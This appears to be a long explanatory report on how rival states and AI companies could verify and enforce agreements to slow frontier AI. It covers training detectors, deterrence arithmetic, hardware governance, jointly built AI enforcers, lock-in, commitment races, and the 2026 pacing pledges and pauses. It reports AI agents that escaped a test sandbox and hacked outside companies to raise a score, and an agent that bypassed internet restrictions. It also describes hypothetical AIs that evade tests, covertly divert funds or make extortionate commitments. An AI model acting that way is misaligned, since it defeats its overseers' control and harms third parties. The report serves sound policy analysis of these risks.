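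The detector flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the stretches that contained training, including training disguised in five ways, though it had been given no examples of training. In a continuous test it detected all 188 bursts of training hidden among ordinary requests, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. Kimpson contrasts this with two earlier detectors that learned from labelled examples of training. They reached 97 and 98 per cent accuracy, but some disguises missing from their examples reduced detection sharply, in one case to 43 per cent.

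These results are excellent for one chip running a small model, but they do not yet show that the method would work across a data centre. At the same rate, 10,000 chips would raise about 1,100 false alarms an hour. A large forbidden run would set off many alarms together, so inspectors could ignore isolated ones, but they would then miss small violations.

The monitor also needs a recording of B's own chips doing only permitted work. If B secretly ran training while A was making that recording, the monitor could later miss hidden training and give no sign that it was failing. Inspectors can catch some such failures by running training themselves and checking that the alarm goes off. Kimpson did not test the detector against an operator who studies it and adjusts to it, as a government surely would.

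When B has permission for a declared training run, telling training apart from other work doesn't help A. A must detect whether B is hiding a second run or training for longer than it declared. Kimpson's experiment doesn't show whether current measurements could do this, because all the declared work in it was answering requests or idling.

### How likely detection has to be

Checks won't catch every violation, but they may catch enough to leave a cheater worse off on average. The earlier prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, shows roughly how many is enough. Suppose A and B play it repeatedly, and each values a point in the next round at 0.9 of a point now. If both always cooperate, each gets 3 points a round, worth 3 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 30 in total. If A discovers that B has cheated, both defect from then on, and each gets 1 point a round, worth 10 in total from that time.

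Let q be the chance that A detects a violation in the round when it happens. If B cheats once, it gets 5 points now. In the next round it faces a future worth 10 if A has caught it and 30 if not. The total is

5 + 0.9 × [10q + 30(1 − q)] = 32 − 18q

B gains nothing by cheating if this is 30 or less, which requires q to be at least 1/9, or about 11 per cent. The threshold is the same if B cheats in every round until A catches it. Even fairly poor inspection is enough to deter B here, because B has so much future cooperation to lose.

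The minimum q rises quickly as cheating becomes more valuable. If undetected cheating is worth g points a round instead of 5, q must be at least (g − 3) ÷ 18.

| Value of cheating for one round | Chance of detection needed each round |
|---|---|
| 5 | 11% |
| 10 | 39% |
| 20 | 94% |
| 21 | 100% |
| More than 21 | No chance is high enough |

B would cheat for more than 21 points even if A were certain to find out, because B would lose only 18 points from the end of cooperation. A government might see its choice this way if it expected a secret lead in AI to be decisive. Better sensors would not deter B in that case, so A would need a heavier penalty or a way to stop the violation before B benefited from it.

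A secret project is easier for A to deter if it takes longer to finish. Suppose cheating brings B the usual 5 points a round, plus a large prize if it finishes the project undetected, and A has a 50 per cent chance of detecting the project in each round. If the project takes one round, B will attempt it for any prize worth more than about 46 points. If it takes six rounds, B has less than a 2 per cent chance of finishing undetected, so it will attempt the project only for a prize worth more than about 1,550 points, over 50 times the value of lasting cooperation. Large training runs currently take months, so inspections every week or two could give A many chances to catch one. This works only if discovery stops the project. If B could keep its half-finished model and continue openly, A would know it was losing but be unable to prevent it.

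False alarms would also reduce the value of cooperating, from 30 points to about 24 if A wrongly accused an honest B in 5 per cent of rounds and cooperation then ended for good. Baker and colleagues therefore recommend a gradual response to ambiguous evidence. A could first ask for an explanation, then investigate the suspicious site more closely, then demand more intrusive checks, and in an emergency insist that B switch off the chips during an inspection. This lets A use a sensitive alarm without ending the agreement every time it sounds.

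### Years of work still to do

Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start soon after an agreement, but the technical layers need much more work. Baker and colleagues list the unsolved problems but give no timetable or total budget. The spending they mention is tiny compared with the industry to be monitored. Donors gave $4.1 million in 2024 for research on one family of devices that would monitor and restrict AI chips, and expected to give another $2 million to $10 million for similar work after a 2025 announcement. Installing secure chips could cost far more. Replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion, and companies have bought many more chips since.

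The mechanisms a treaty would need most are also the slowest to develop. Ansari (2026) rated 20 mechanisms in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, on a scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". Cloud companies' billing records are usable today, for example, and software can already recognise AI training when the operator cooperates. But counters that reliably record how much computing a chip has done still need basic development, and Ansari also rates controls built into chips and cryptographic proof of how a model was trained among the least mature mechanisms.

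Ansari adopts an earlier estimate that such features would take chip companies 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough to be useful, or five and a half to eight years in total. If the companies had begun in April 2026, when Ansari's paper appeared, the chips would be in wide use between late 2031 and 2034. Meanwhile, the small group of companies that inspectors would need to watch may grow as more countries learn to make advanced chips.

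Sensors and taps outside the chips could be ready sooner because they don't require a new generation of chips, but they would still take a large manufacturing effort. The most precise version might need millions of devices, one for every AI chip, though one per server rack would be enough if A could accept larger errors. Both sides would have to inspect the devices for hidden functions, and expert teams would need to try to break the system before either government relied on it.

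Ansari argues that the equipment doesn't have to be tamper-proof, as long as tampering leaves evidence. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency already work to that standard. This makes the engineering easier, but governments still have to deal with any violation the system reports.

### When a violation needs only a few chips

All these checks work best when a dangerous project needs thousands of chips, and that number is likely to fall. Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing, and each new generation of chips is faster. Suppose a model needs 80,000 of today's chips to train, and the number halves every year. After three years it would take 10,000 chips, about as many as the smallest site that satellites can reliably find would hold. After ten years it would take about 80, which would fit in an ordinary building.

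Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the search for hidden sites would fail first. Inspectors can monitor every known chip, even if a violation needs only a few, and can cut the power to a monitored facility as a last resort. An undeclared cluster of a few dozen chips would escape this monitoring, and fewer people would work there who might report it.

An agreement could try to slow this trend by restricting the research behind it, but research is even harder to monitor than training. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study of the technical improvements behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed about half of those improvements with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. Scher, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has helped draft a treaty to halt the most advanced AI development,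 calls a cluster of that size effectively undetectable.

The other half needed more, and many ideas that succeed in small experiments fail in large ones, so someone who wanted to be sure that an idea worked would eventually need a bigger and more visible cluster. Scher also estimates that tens of thousands of people are able to advance the field, few enough for governments to monitor. Making the research illegal might reduce research effort to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, but Scher calls this figure speculative.

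Scher lists 28 measures that might help. They include rewards and asylum for whistleblowers, international search warrants, sting operations, software that monitors researchers' work computers, and inspectors who work full time inside laboratories, as they have at American nuclear power plants since 1978. Many of these would intrude much further into people's lives than a clamp on a power cable. They also require police, courts, intelligence services and an international authority that both sides would let in. One discouraging precedent is the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets members demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, though none has ever done so.

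Baker and colleagues accept that no agreement could keep AI below a fixed level of ability indefinitely. They think verification could give governments time to understand the most advanced systems and prepare defences before others can build those systems. This aim is more modest than ending the competition, but it might be enough if the greatest danger comes from moving too fast.

### What AI itself contributes

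Very little of this depends on advanced AI. Cameras, seals and network taps are ordinary engineering, inspectors and spies have done this kind of work for decades, and the statistical method in Kimpson's detector dates from 2008.

AI could be most useful for analyzing what other devices collect. Unlike a fixed program, which can only run the tests its designers thought of, an AI auditor could follow up a suspicious result with new tests. Scher suggests using AI to review all the code at high-risk laboratories, which would be far too much work for human inspectors. The AI would report only possible violations, so the inspection would expose fewer secrets. Somebody would still have to confirm that the laboratory had submitted all its code and that the reviewing system was competent and would not sabotage the inspection. AI may also reduce the work of proving mathematically that the inspectors'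 own software is free of certain flaws. Baker and colleagues say it is unclear when AI auditors will be reliable enough.

Automating research also weakens whistleblowing, one of the few layers of verification that are ready now. Meta credited 529 people with contributing to Llama 3, and Google credited 1,254 for an early version of Gemini. Any of them might have noticed a large violation and reported it. If AI systems do most of the research, a secret project will need far fewer people, and copies of an AI system are much easier to hide than a team of scientists. But governments could monitor AI systems that do research far more closely than human researchers, with fewer legal and moral objections. Developers could also train these systems to report violations, though a government that controlled them could try to remove that training.

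AI seems likely to help most with checking the work that B declares and least with finding what B hides. A cheat will exploit the weakest check, so better AI auditors may not raise the overall chance of detection much unless states also keep track of the chips.

### From watching to stopping

This kind of monitoring leaves later governments fairly free to change their minds. They can raise the limit on training, send the inspectors home or disconnect the sensors, and the other side will see them do it. The same freedom makes the agreement fragile, because a country can leave whenever it wants. After that, the outcome depends on familiar tools such as sanctions, export controls and military threats.

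Some of the hardware could enforce the rules as well as monitor compliance. Baker and colleagues describe chips that would refuse to run work that breaks the agreement, or would slow down unless they regularly received a new licence. Such chips would be useless to a hidden data centre once their licences ran out, which might make up for the difficulty of finding hidden sites. But whoever issued the licences could also shut down a rival's economy or hospitals, if these had come to depend on AI. Requiring several countries to approve any shutdown would reduce that danger, but would let one of them protect a cheat by withholding approval. A and B would then need to agree on who, or what, should have the power to shut down the chips.

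## AI systems built jointly to enforce an agreement

A and B could build the enforcer together so that neither of them holds the switch. To see why they might want one, suppose A would win a war against B with probability 0.9, and the war would cost each side $1 trillion. Both would do better to settle the dispute by rolling a ten-sided die, which could give A the same 0.9 chance of winning without the destruction. But if A loses the roll, it can attack anyway. B would then lose with probability 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.99, so B has no reason to roll unless something can hold A to the result.

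In the most ambitious proposals for AI coordination, the parties would build an AI system to carry out their bargain, or combine their own AI systems into one, so that neither side could back out later.

### Merging two goals into one

In *trade or merge?*, the computer engineer Wei Dai (2008) compared two ways for companies to cooperate. If they trade, they have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss some good deals because each knows things the other doesn't. If they merge, they avoid some of these problems but must keep managers and staff working for the owners instead of for themselves. Dai thought two AIs could merge without that last problem by building a third AI to pursue a weighted average of their goals, then handing it everything they owned and knew. Each would need to check the new AI only once, during construction, which seemed to Dai much easier than proving what code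 an existing AI is running.

The weights record the terms of the bargain. Suppose two AIs, A and B, control 100 units of resources between them. If they remain rivals, they will waste 40 units on weapons and defences, which leaves 50 for A's goals and 10 for B's. They agree to merge and split the saving equally, so A's goals should get 70 units and B's 30. Let x be the amount the new AI spends on A's goals. If extra units matter less to each side the more it already has, the merged goal might be to maximise

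w × ln(x) + (1 − w) × ln(100 − x)

where ln is the natural logarithm. This is largest when x = 100w, so the two set w at 0.7. A gets the larger weight because it would have done better without a deal. If the merged AI later finds another 100 units, it will spend 140 on A's goals and 60 on B's, with no new negotiation.

Giving a side's goals some weight doesn't always guarantee that side a share of the resources. If every unit of resources is worth as much as the last, the merged goal becomes 0.7x + 0.3(100 − x), and the new AI spends everything on A's goals. A participant in a later online discussion of Dai's idea pointed out that the same can happen if one side's goals turn out to be much easier to satisfy. So B would want a guaranteed minimum, and the two would have to bargain over that as well.

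Dai suggested that a whole society of AIs might merge voluntarily into a single agent. *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* (2019) replies to the economist Robin Hanson, who had compared people in a world of far more capable robots to pensioners choosing a country to retire in. Hanson argued that people would be safe if the robots kept the peace among themselves with the same laws that protected human property. Dai answered that AIs that can merge don't need laws among themselves, so trying to preserve our legal institutions to protect people would probably be futile.

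Dai's second conclusion concerns AI systems that people can shut down or modify, which seemingly couldn't merge with systems that nobody can shut down. If merging brings a large competitive advantage, systems under human control will lose out to the others. Competition would then wear away human control, the kind of value erosion that easy coordination was supposed to prevent. People could also be left out of the bargain. European powers fought each other for centuries, yet they divided most of Africa among themselves more or less peacefully, at the expense of the people who lived there.

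Hanson found it implausible that AI would be vastly better at coordination, because many things besides conflicting values get in the way, and even parties with identical values can coordinate badly. Dai thought conflicting values accounted for most of the difficulty. Dai's view has some support from large companies, where staff shirk, expand their own departments and protect themselves from blame, and nobody can enforce an agreement to stop. But Glass's tournament supports Hanson's view, because two strategies that both rewarded cooperation still took everything from each other.

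Other participants doubted that AIs would have goals in a form they could combine. Any goals a neural network has may be spread across its weights, with no separate part for another system to read and average. AI systems may also differ far more than people do, and software that can copy itself anywhere may be harder to punish than a person with a body. Nobody has merged two AI systems in Dai's sense, and he gave no date for when it might happen.

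### Six ways to make a promise believable

Merging is the most complete way for AIs to bind themselves, but there are others. Anni Leskelä's *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* surveys the options for a future in which several powerful AI systems compete and none can dominate the rest. She wrote it at the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies conflict between AI systems.

| Mechanism | Why others might believe the promise | Main difficulty |
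|---|---|---|
| Transparent design | Each AI can read the other's code or goals, as program equilibrium requires | Modern AI is opaque, and an AI could arrange a betrayal before opening itself to inspection |
| Central arbitrator | A far more capable system judges whether each party is sincere | Running it may cost more than the deals are worth |
| Network of trust | A trusts B and B trusts C, so B can vouch for C | It depends on which systems happen to understand each other |
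| Automatic device | A simple machine responds to a breach in a fixed way | It can't represent complicated terms or adapt to surprises |
| Delegation | A party sends an agent whose incentives favour keeping the deal | The other side must already believe that the agent has those incentives |
| Repetition and punishment | Breaking a promise would spoil future deals | An AI may stay honest only until the stakes are high enough |

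The arbitrator comes closest to a jointly built enforcer. Leskelä's version only checks promises and leaves punishment to others, which might make it acceptable to parties that would refuse a common ruler. If several equally capable parties built it together, each could be fairly confident that no other had secretly biased it. But the arbitrator would have to be far more capable than any of them, and remain so as they improved. Leskelä illustrates the difficulty with a worm that has 302 neurons, which researchers still largely fail to understand despite having vastly more neurons themselves.

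One reader thought the comparison was too pessimistic. Researchers know how the worm's neurons connect but not how strong the connections are, whereas an AI could provide a complete copy of itself for testing. Attestation might then show that the copy matches the system in use. But the copy might recognise the tests, and its owner might have started some other plan beforehand.

Leskelä expects that the first very capable AIs may be poor at making credible promises, though they or their successors might later redesign themselves to be more transparent if trust proves profitable. Rivals would then have the least help with commitment early on, when they might need it most, but she gives no dates for these changes. She also suggests that an expensive arbitrator might be needed only for a while, because by the time the parties could do without it, they might be "thoroughly locked into a decently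 cooperative state".

### Agreements that future AIs will have to keep

Rivals may not want to wait for any of this before making a deal. Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer then at OpenAI and writing in a personal capacity, argued that a promise about what will happen after AGI is worth little if the AIs that later act for each side would break the law for their owners.

In his example, companies X and Y consider splitting the profits from AGI and following the same minimum safety rules, so that neither has to race. X worries that Y will tell its AGI to maximise the value of Y's shares. That AGI could create a second agent that secretly earns money and sends it straight to Y's shareholders. Because the money would bypass Y, X would struggle to claim its part even if it found out. Y's AGI might also corrupt the legal process. X can foresee all this, so it probably won't sign.

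O'Keefe's remedy is for both companies to promise that every sufficiently advanced AI they train, use or benefit from will follow the law. A neutral inspector, bound by confidentiality, would examine each system and how its developers built it. The companies would instruct their AIs to treat the agreement as binding. Neither could use AI against the other in a legal dispute unless both had equal access to it. O'Keefe thought such an agreement probably wouldn't be watertight but would make the parties much more willing to sign.

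The remedy depends on contract law, courts and inspectors, which Dai expected merged AIs to do without. It also suits companies better than states, because a government can change its own laws. O'Keefe mentions Ukraine, which gave up its Soviet nuclear weapons in return for security assurances that Russia later violated. An AI that obeyed only Russian law might not have stopped Russia from violating them.

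### A bargain that nobody can undo

Suppose engineers overcome all these difficulties and build an enforcer that never forgets the terms, can't be bribed and is too strong to defy. A and B can now end their arms race. They can also make almost any other arrangement permanent, as Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman explain in *AGI and lock-in*. Their argument has five steps:

1. Powers with different values agree on a compromise and build AI systems whose goal is to uphold it.
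2. The compromise survives intact. The systems keep copies in many places and correct any errors, so only a worldwide disaster or a deliberate attack could destroy them all. The copies can include whole AI minds, which can apply the terms to cases that nobody foresaw.
3. The systems stay loyal. They regularly go back to an earlier, tested state, and copies that have learned less supervise copies that have learned more. For a hard case, the institution can start up several fresh copies of the original and compare their answers.
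4. Nobody can overthrow them. With most of the world's military and economic power behind it, the institution can build more loyal AIs than there are potential rebels, and use them to watch for threats.
5. The arrangement therefore lasts until something outside stops it, or until its own goals tell it to stop.

Finnveden and colleagues think such an institution could last for at least millions of years. They consider it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years, unless it met an alien civilisation. These claims are much more about what AGI would make feasible than about what people would choose. The third step also requires control over the goals of advanced AI, which nobody yet knows how to achieve. But an institution without serious rivals would find this easier than competing companies do, because it could use AI no more capable than people and take as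 long as it liked to test it.

The fourth step could be cheap. In 2022, it cost about $10 an hour to rent roughly as much computing power as a human brain has. At that price, assigning one AI to watch one person all year would cost $87,600. The price of computing has historically fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 every ten years, and at the fastest rate the cost would be under $300 after a decade. Finnveden and colleagues doubt that stability would require watching people this closely. It might be enough to control the most destructive weapons and stop anyone from leaving for space without permission.

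Getting rival powers to agree seems to be a bigger obstacle to lock-in than the cost. AI that can enforce a compromise would make agreement easier, because each power could trust the others to keep their side. The same ability that lets governments end an arms race would also help them lock in the future for everyone who comes after them.

The parties could also end up with a permanent enforcer without choosing one at the outset. They could start with one built to last a few decades, then keep extending its life and its terms as they grew more confident. Even if a society had only a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of entering an arrangement it could never undo, the chance of it doing so within 1,000 years would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent.

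Finnveden and colleagues don't regard all stability as bad, since people might want to protect basic human rights for a very long time or prevent anyone from locking in something worse. They suggest that an institution could resist every source of change except a few that people endorse, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. An agreement designed this way might keep some of the force of a permanent one while still leaving later people a choice.

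### Three ways to leave a door open

An expiry date is the simplest safeguard. In the earlier repeated game between A and B, permanent cooperation was worth 30 points to each side and permanent defection 10. If each round lasts a year, an enforcer that shuts down after T years secures 1 − 0.9ᵀ of the 20-point difference, which is 65 per cent for ten years and 96 per cent for thirty. Parties who discount the future this heavily lose little by letting later generations decide for themselves.

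As the end date approaches, each side will prepare for the enforcer to shut down, and a side that expects to win the race afterwards will have little reason to renew. A rolling term would help. If A and B decide every year whether to add another year to a ten-year agreement, either can leave, but the other always has ten years' notice. This works for rivals who would both rather stop competing, but not against Carlsmith's locusts, which would require a permanent ban.

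Alternatively, the enforcer could change the terms only when every party consents. The commitment stays as strong as before, since no party can escape alone, but whoever benefits from the old terms can block new ones. Even if B would by now have grown as strong as A, A has no reason to give up its weight of 0.7. Consent is also harder to get when there are more parties. If each has an independent 90 per cent chance of accepting a sensible change, two parties will both accept it 81 per cent of the time, ten will all accept it 35 per cent of the time, and a hundred will almost never all accept it.

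Later generations get a say only if the founders arranged for one. A complete merger is the worst case, because the original parties no longer exist to give consent. The merged AI would also tend to resist a new goal, since pursuing it would usually serve its present goal less well.

A third option is to limit what the enforcer does. An enforcer that only caps the size of AI training runs leaves people free to change everything else. But rivals can then shift their competition to whatever it doesn't cover, such as smaller models or conventional weapons. The enforcer also doesn't bind A if A can switch it off. If nobody can switch it off, it must be able to defend itself against a great power, and a system that strong could do much more than cap training runs. It would then be hard to distinguish from the world government in Assadi's list of conditions.

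For an ordinary arms race, a narrow agreement with a long rolling term seems the best compromise, because it keeps most of the benefit and lets either side leave eventually. The case for an enforcer that nobody can stop is strongest against rivals who would never agree to stop competing, but those rivals would not have consented to the enforcer either.

### Whoever commits first

Reliable commitment also helps people who make threats. The standard illustration is the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and each can dare or swerve. With A's payoff first, it might look like this:

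| | B swerves | B dares |
|---|---|---|
| **A swerves** | 3, 3 | 1, 5 |
| **A dares** | 5, 1 | −9, −9 |

If A visibly throws its steering wheel out of the window, B's best reply is to swerve, and A gets 5 points. But B can do the same, and if both throw out their wheels before seeing what the other has done, they crash and get −9 each.

In *The "Commitment Races" problem*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) argues that advanced AIs might face this situation constantly. An agent that cares only about the consequences of its actions will threaten anyone likely to give in, and will itself give in to a credible threat. It therefore gains by committing before others do, even if it has not yet thought carefully.

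His most worrying example involves two AIs, A and B, that each commit early on to punishing bullies but define bullying slightly differently. Suppose they have to divide $100 and get nothing if they fail to agree, and B has no use for more than $50. One standard of fairness, the Nash bargaining solution, maximises the product of the two sides' gains, which gives each of them $50. Another, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, gives each side the same fraction of the most it could gain, which means $66.67 for A and $33.33 for B. If A has committed to the second standard and B to the first, they demand $116.67 in total. Each sees the other as a bully, and neither can back down.

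Serious threats and damaging fights are fairly rare among people today, but Kokotajlo suggests they might not be as rare among AIs. An AI could make a devastating commitment just by altering its own code, might be harder to retaliate against, and might care less about its reputation. He holds these views tentatively and isn't sure the problem is big.

Leskelä is more hopeful, because making a commitment credible usually requires some help from the other side. Someone who wants a deal has good reason to check the offer, but the target of a threat can decline to look. A kidnapper also can't realistically hire a lawyer to draft an enforceable contract to kill the hostages. Crude devices, such as a weapon that fires automatically, are exceptions because they need little checking. They suit threats better than complicated trades, and they are dangerous when they malfunction. Nuclear forces have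 come close to launching by mistake because of unusual weather.

A joint enforcer could refuse to back threats, and Leskelä suggests giving her arbitrator some minimal rules against aggression. The enforcer's builders would then have to define the difference between hard bargaining and extortion, which the two AIs in Kokotajlo's example couldn't agree on. Another proposal is a compulsory delay before any commitment becomes binding, so each side can see the other's announcement and withdraw its own. The delay could start a new race over who withdraws last, and it only works if everyone accepts it.

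### Making the crash less costly

In 2022, Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer proposed a remedy called a safe Pareto improvement. The two sides change the consequences of their choices so that, however the original game would have gone, neither ends up worse off and at least one can end up better off. The drivers don't have to agree on who should swerve.

*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) gives an example based on the game above. B has a third option, to concede, which gives A 8 points and B nothing. B would never choose it, because swerving always earns B more. But conceding produces the highest total, so both could gain if A paid B to do it.

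Before playing, A and B make a binding agreement. Each will write "dare" or "swerve" on a piece of paper, and they will reveal their papers at the same moment. The agreement then determines what they actually do:

| What they write | Payoffs without the agreement | What they do instead | New payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | B concedes and A pays B 4 | 4, 4 |
| A dares, B swerves | 5, 1 | B concedes and A pays B 3 | 5, 3 |
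| A swerves, B dares | 1, 5 | B concedes and A pays B 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both dare | −9, −9 | They crash with probability 5/12 and otherwise both swerve | −2, −2 |

Each new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5. Changing all of a player's payoffs this way doesn't alter which choice is better. In both versions, for example, A should dare only if it thinks B is more than five-sixths likely to swerve. Each side can therefore expect the other to write what it would otherwise have done. Neither side has to give up its reputation for toughness. Both have reason to sign even if they disagree completely about who would have won.

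AIs that can read each other's code might enforce an agreement without written contracts or payments. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) describes programs that first work out how they would have acted by default. If the result would be wasteful and both programs are built this way, they replace it with an outcome that is better for both.

The method makes conflict less harmful, but it doesn't remove the incentive to threaten. A still does best when it dares and B swerves, so it still gains by throwing out its steering wheel first. The two may also disagree about which improvement to adopt. Under a different agreement, A could get 2 points more than before in every row of the table while B got the same as before. That is also a safe Pareto improvement, and A would prefer it when it expects that it will dare and B will swerve.

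In Sauerberg and Oesterheld's experiments with randomly generated games, letting the players pay each other made such improvements considerably more common and more valuable. The experiments assume that both players can bind themselves to the agreement before they play. Two governments in a crisis would need a way to do that before either had made a threat it could not withdraw.

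## The 2026 attempts to slow frontier AI by agreement

In 2026 the leading AI companies began to discuss slowing down together, and the American and Chinese governments began to discuss the risks of AI. They used open letters, pledges, outside evaluators and summits, with no jointly built enforcer and no chips that report the computations they run. The year therefore shows how far rivals get with ordinary tools, and whether they fail because they don't want a deal, can't check on each other or can't punish cheating.

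### A letter, an essay, an accord and a dialogue

On July 21, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies while trying to score higher on a security test. One was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the breach forced the company to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

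A week later, more than 1,200 employees of companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to back international work on "technical and governance tools" for controlling the speed of automated AI development, in which AI is used to build better AI, according to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). The signatories wanted the means to slow down if it ever became necessary, as Nolan explained in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026), but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. OpenAI backed the letter, saying that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future". Because nobody promised to slow down, there was no commitment to verify or break.

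Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, went further in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months a group of agents like OpenAI's could take over much of the internet. He proposed three steps:

1. Each leading company gives a team of outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so they can verify that it keeps its safety commitments.
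2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step alone. Altman agreed that the industry should pace frontier development and pledged to give evaluators the same access at OpenAI. Elon Musk of xAI wrote "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan. Governments were less supportive. President Trump answered that "whoever wins AI wins", and China dismissed the call as a "Cold War playbook", according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

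On September 29, Trump presented a voluntary accord in which the companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that he praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". The accord did not specify who would pay the evaluators, what they would see or whom they would report to.

Four days earlier, the White House had announced a dialogue with China to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and a channel for reporting AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes almost identical wording from both governments, except that the US government calls the technology "super intelligence".

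| | What they promised | How anyone could check | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| July letter | Nothing, since it was a request | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| Amodei's first step | Employee-like access for evaluators | Evaluators can say what access they have | Bad publicity |
| White House accord | Work with outside auditors or evaluators | Companies announce their partners | Bad publicity |
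| US–China dialogue | Exchange views, next by November | Both sides know whether they met | Talks stall |
| US–China incident channel | A way to alert each other | Neither side can easily tell if the other hides an incident | No penalty announced |

None of these promises limits how fast anyone may develop AI, which makes them much easier to keep than a real slowdown would be.

### Evaluators move in

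Since September, the companies have made the most progress on the evaluators. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a similar, earlier pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI, examine their most capable internal models for signs that the models might act against their developers.

In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees company computers, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessors. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that the six still can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what it covers.

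Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help criminals or competitors. The evaluators see this confidential information and report their conclusions, much as the confidential AI auditors described earlier would. The evaluators are slower than software and can read far less, but they can ask awkward questions and notice when an answer sounds wrong.

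The evaluators' independence is less secure. The companies choose their own evaluators, and Reuters found that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, though Anthropic later became more open. METR has the best terms, while Anthropic's other partners, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, have narrower access. Partners in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers need approval to publish.

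OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on November 16. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz considers the assessors good choices, but argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) that the agreements fall short of the employee-like access Altman had pledged. In October, OpenAI fired three employees for what it said were breaches of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Whatever the reason for the firings, the private staff interviews that METR wants will be much less useful if employees are afraid to speak.

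Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluation may "not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings carry little weight in decisions. Apollo is one of OpenAI's four assessors, so it has an interest in asking for more access, resources and influence. Still, the warning points to a gap even in METR's arrangement with Anthropic, under which METR can publish a damning report but Anthropic decides whether to stop.

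Amodei thinks competition itself can spread good practice, a process he calls a "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices had attracted them. He says other companies almost always become more interested in the practice afterward. Altman's quick pledge and OpenAI's decision to admit evaluators fit this account. But if Mowshowitz is right, competition encouraged OpenAI to match the announcement more closely than the access given to evaluators.

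### Pausing without an agreement

Both companies also slowed parts of their work on their own. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI describes a two-week pause in some of the training that prepares its latest models for release, and a longer hold, until August 28, on its largest planned training run. Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. OpenAI paused training again in September after an agent bypassed its internet restrictions, as the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

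On November 30, Amodei announced two more steps. Anthropic would delay the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January 2027 according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*. It would also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using that model in research to make future models more capable.

These pauses delayed the companies' work and didn't depend on anyone else's consent, so the companies are sometimes willing to slow down. But the pauses were short, most followed security failures, and each company decided for itself when to resume. Punto Informatico notes that Anthropic and its competitors kept announcing more powerful models after the September essay.

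A policy change at Anthropic in February helps explain why they were short. The company had previously promised to pause if its safeguards were inadequate, but under the new policy it would do so only if it had a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). If every company followed that rule, a leader with a four-month advantage could pause for at most four months, and a company in second place would never pause. As in the prisoner's dilemma, two companies level with each other would both carry on, even if both would rather stop.

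Amodei applies a similar rule to countries. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he wants any slowdown to preserve America's lead over China and supports restricting the chips and chipmaking equipment China can buy.

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström thinks the 14-day wait is absurdly short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he supposes, optimistically in his view, that self-improving AI would take six more generations of models to reach the level that worries him. Six waits would total 84 days. Amodei has proposed that the law might require 60 to 90 days instead, or 12 to 18 months over six generations. That is close to the "extra year or two" that he said could greatly reduce the danger. Both totals are generous because they assume that each wait delays the next model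 by its full length, when researchers could keep working with the previous model in the meantime.

### Which obstacle came first

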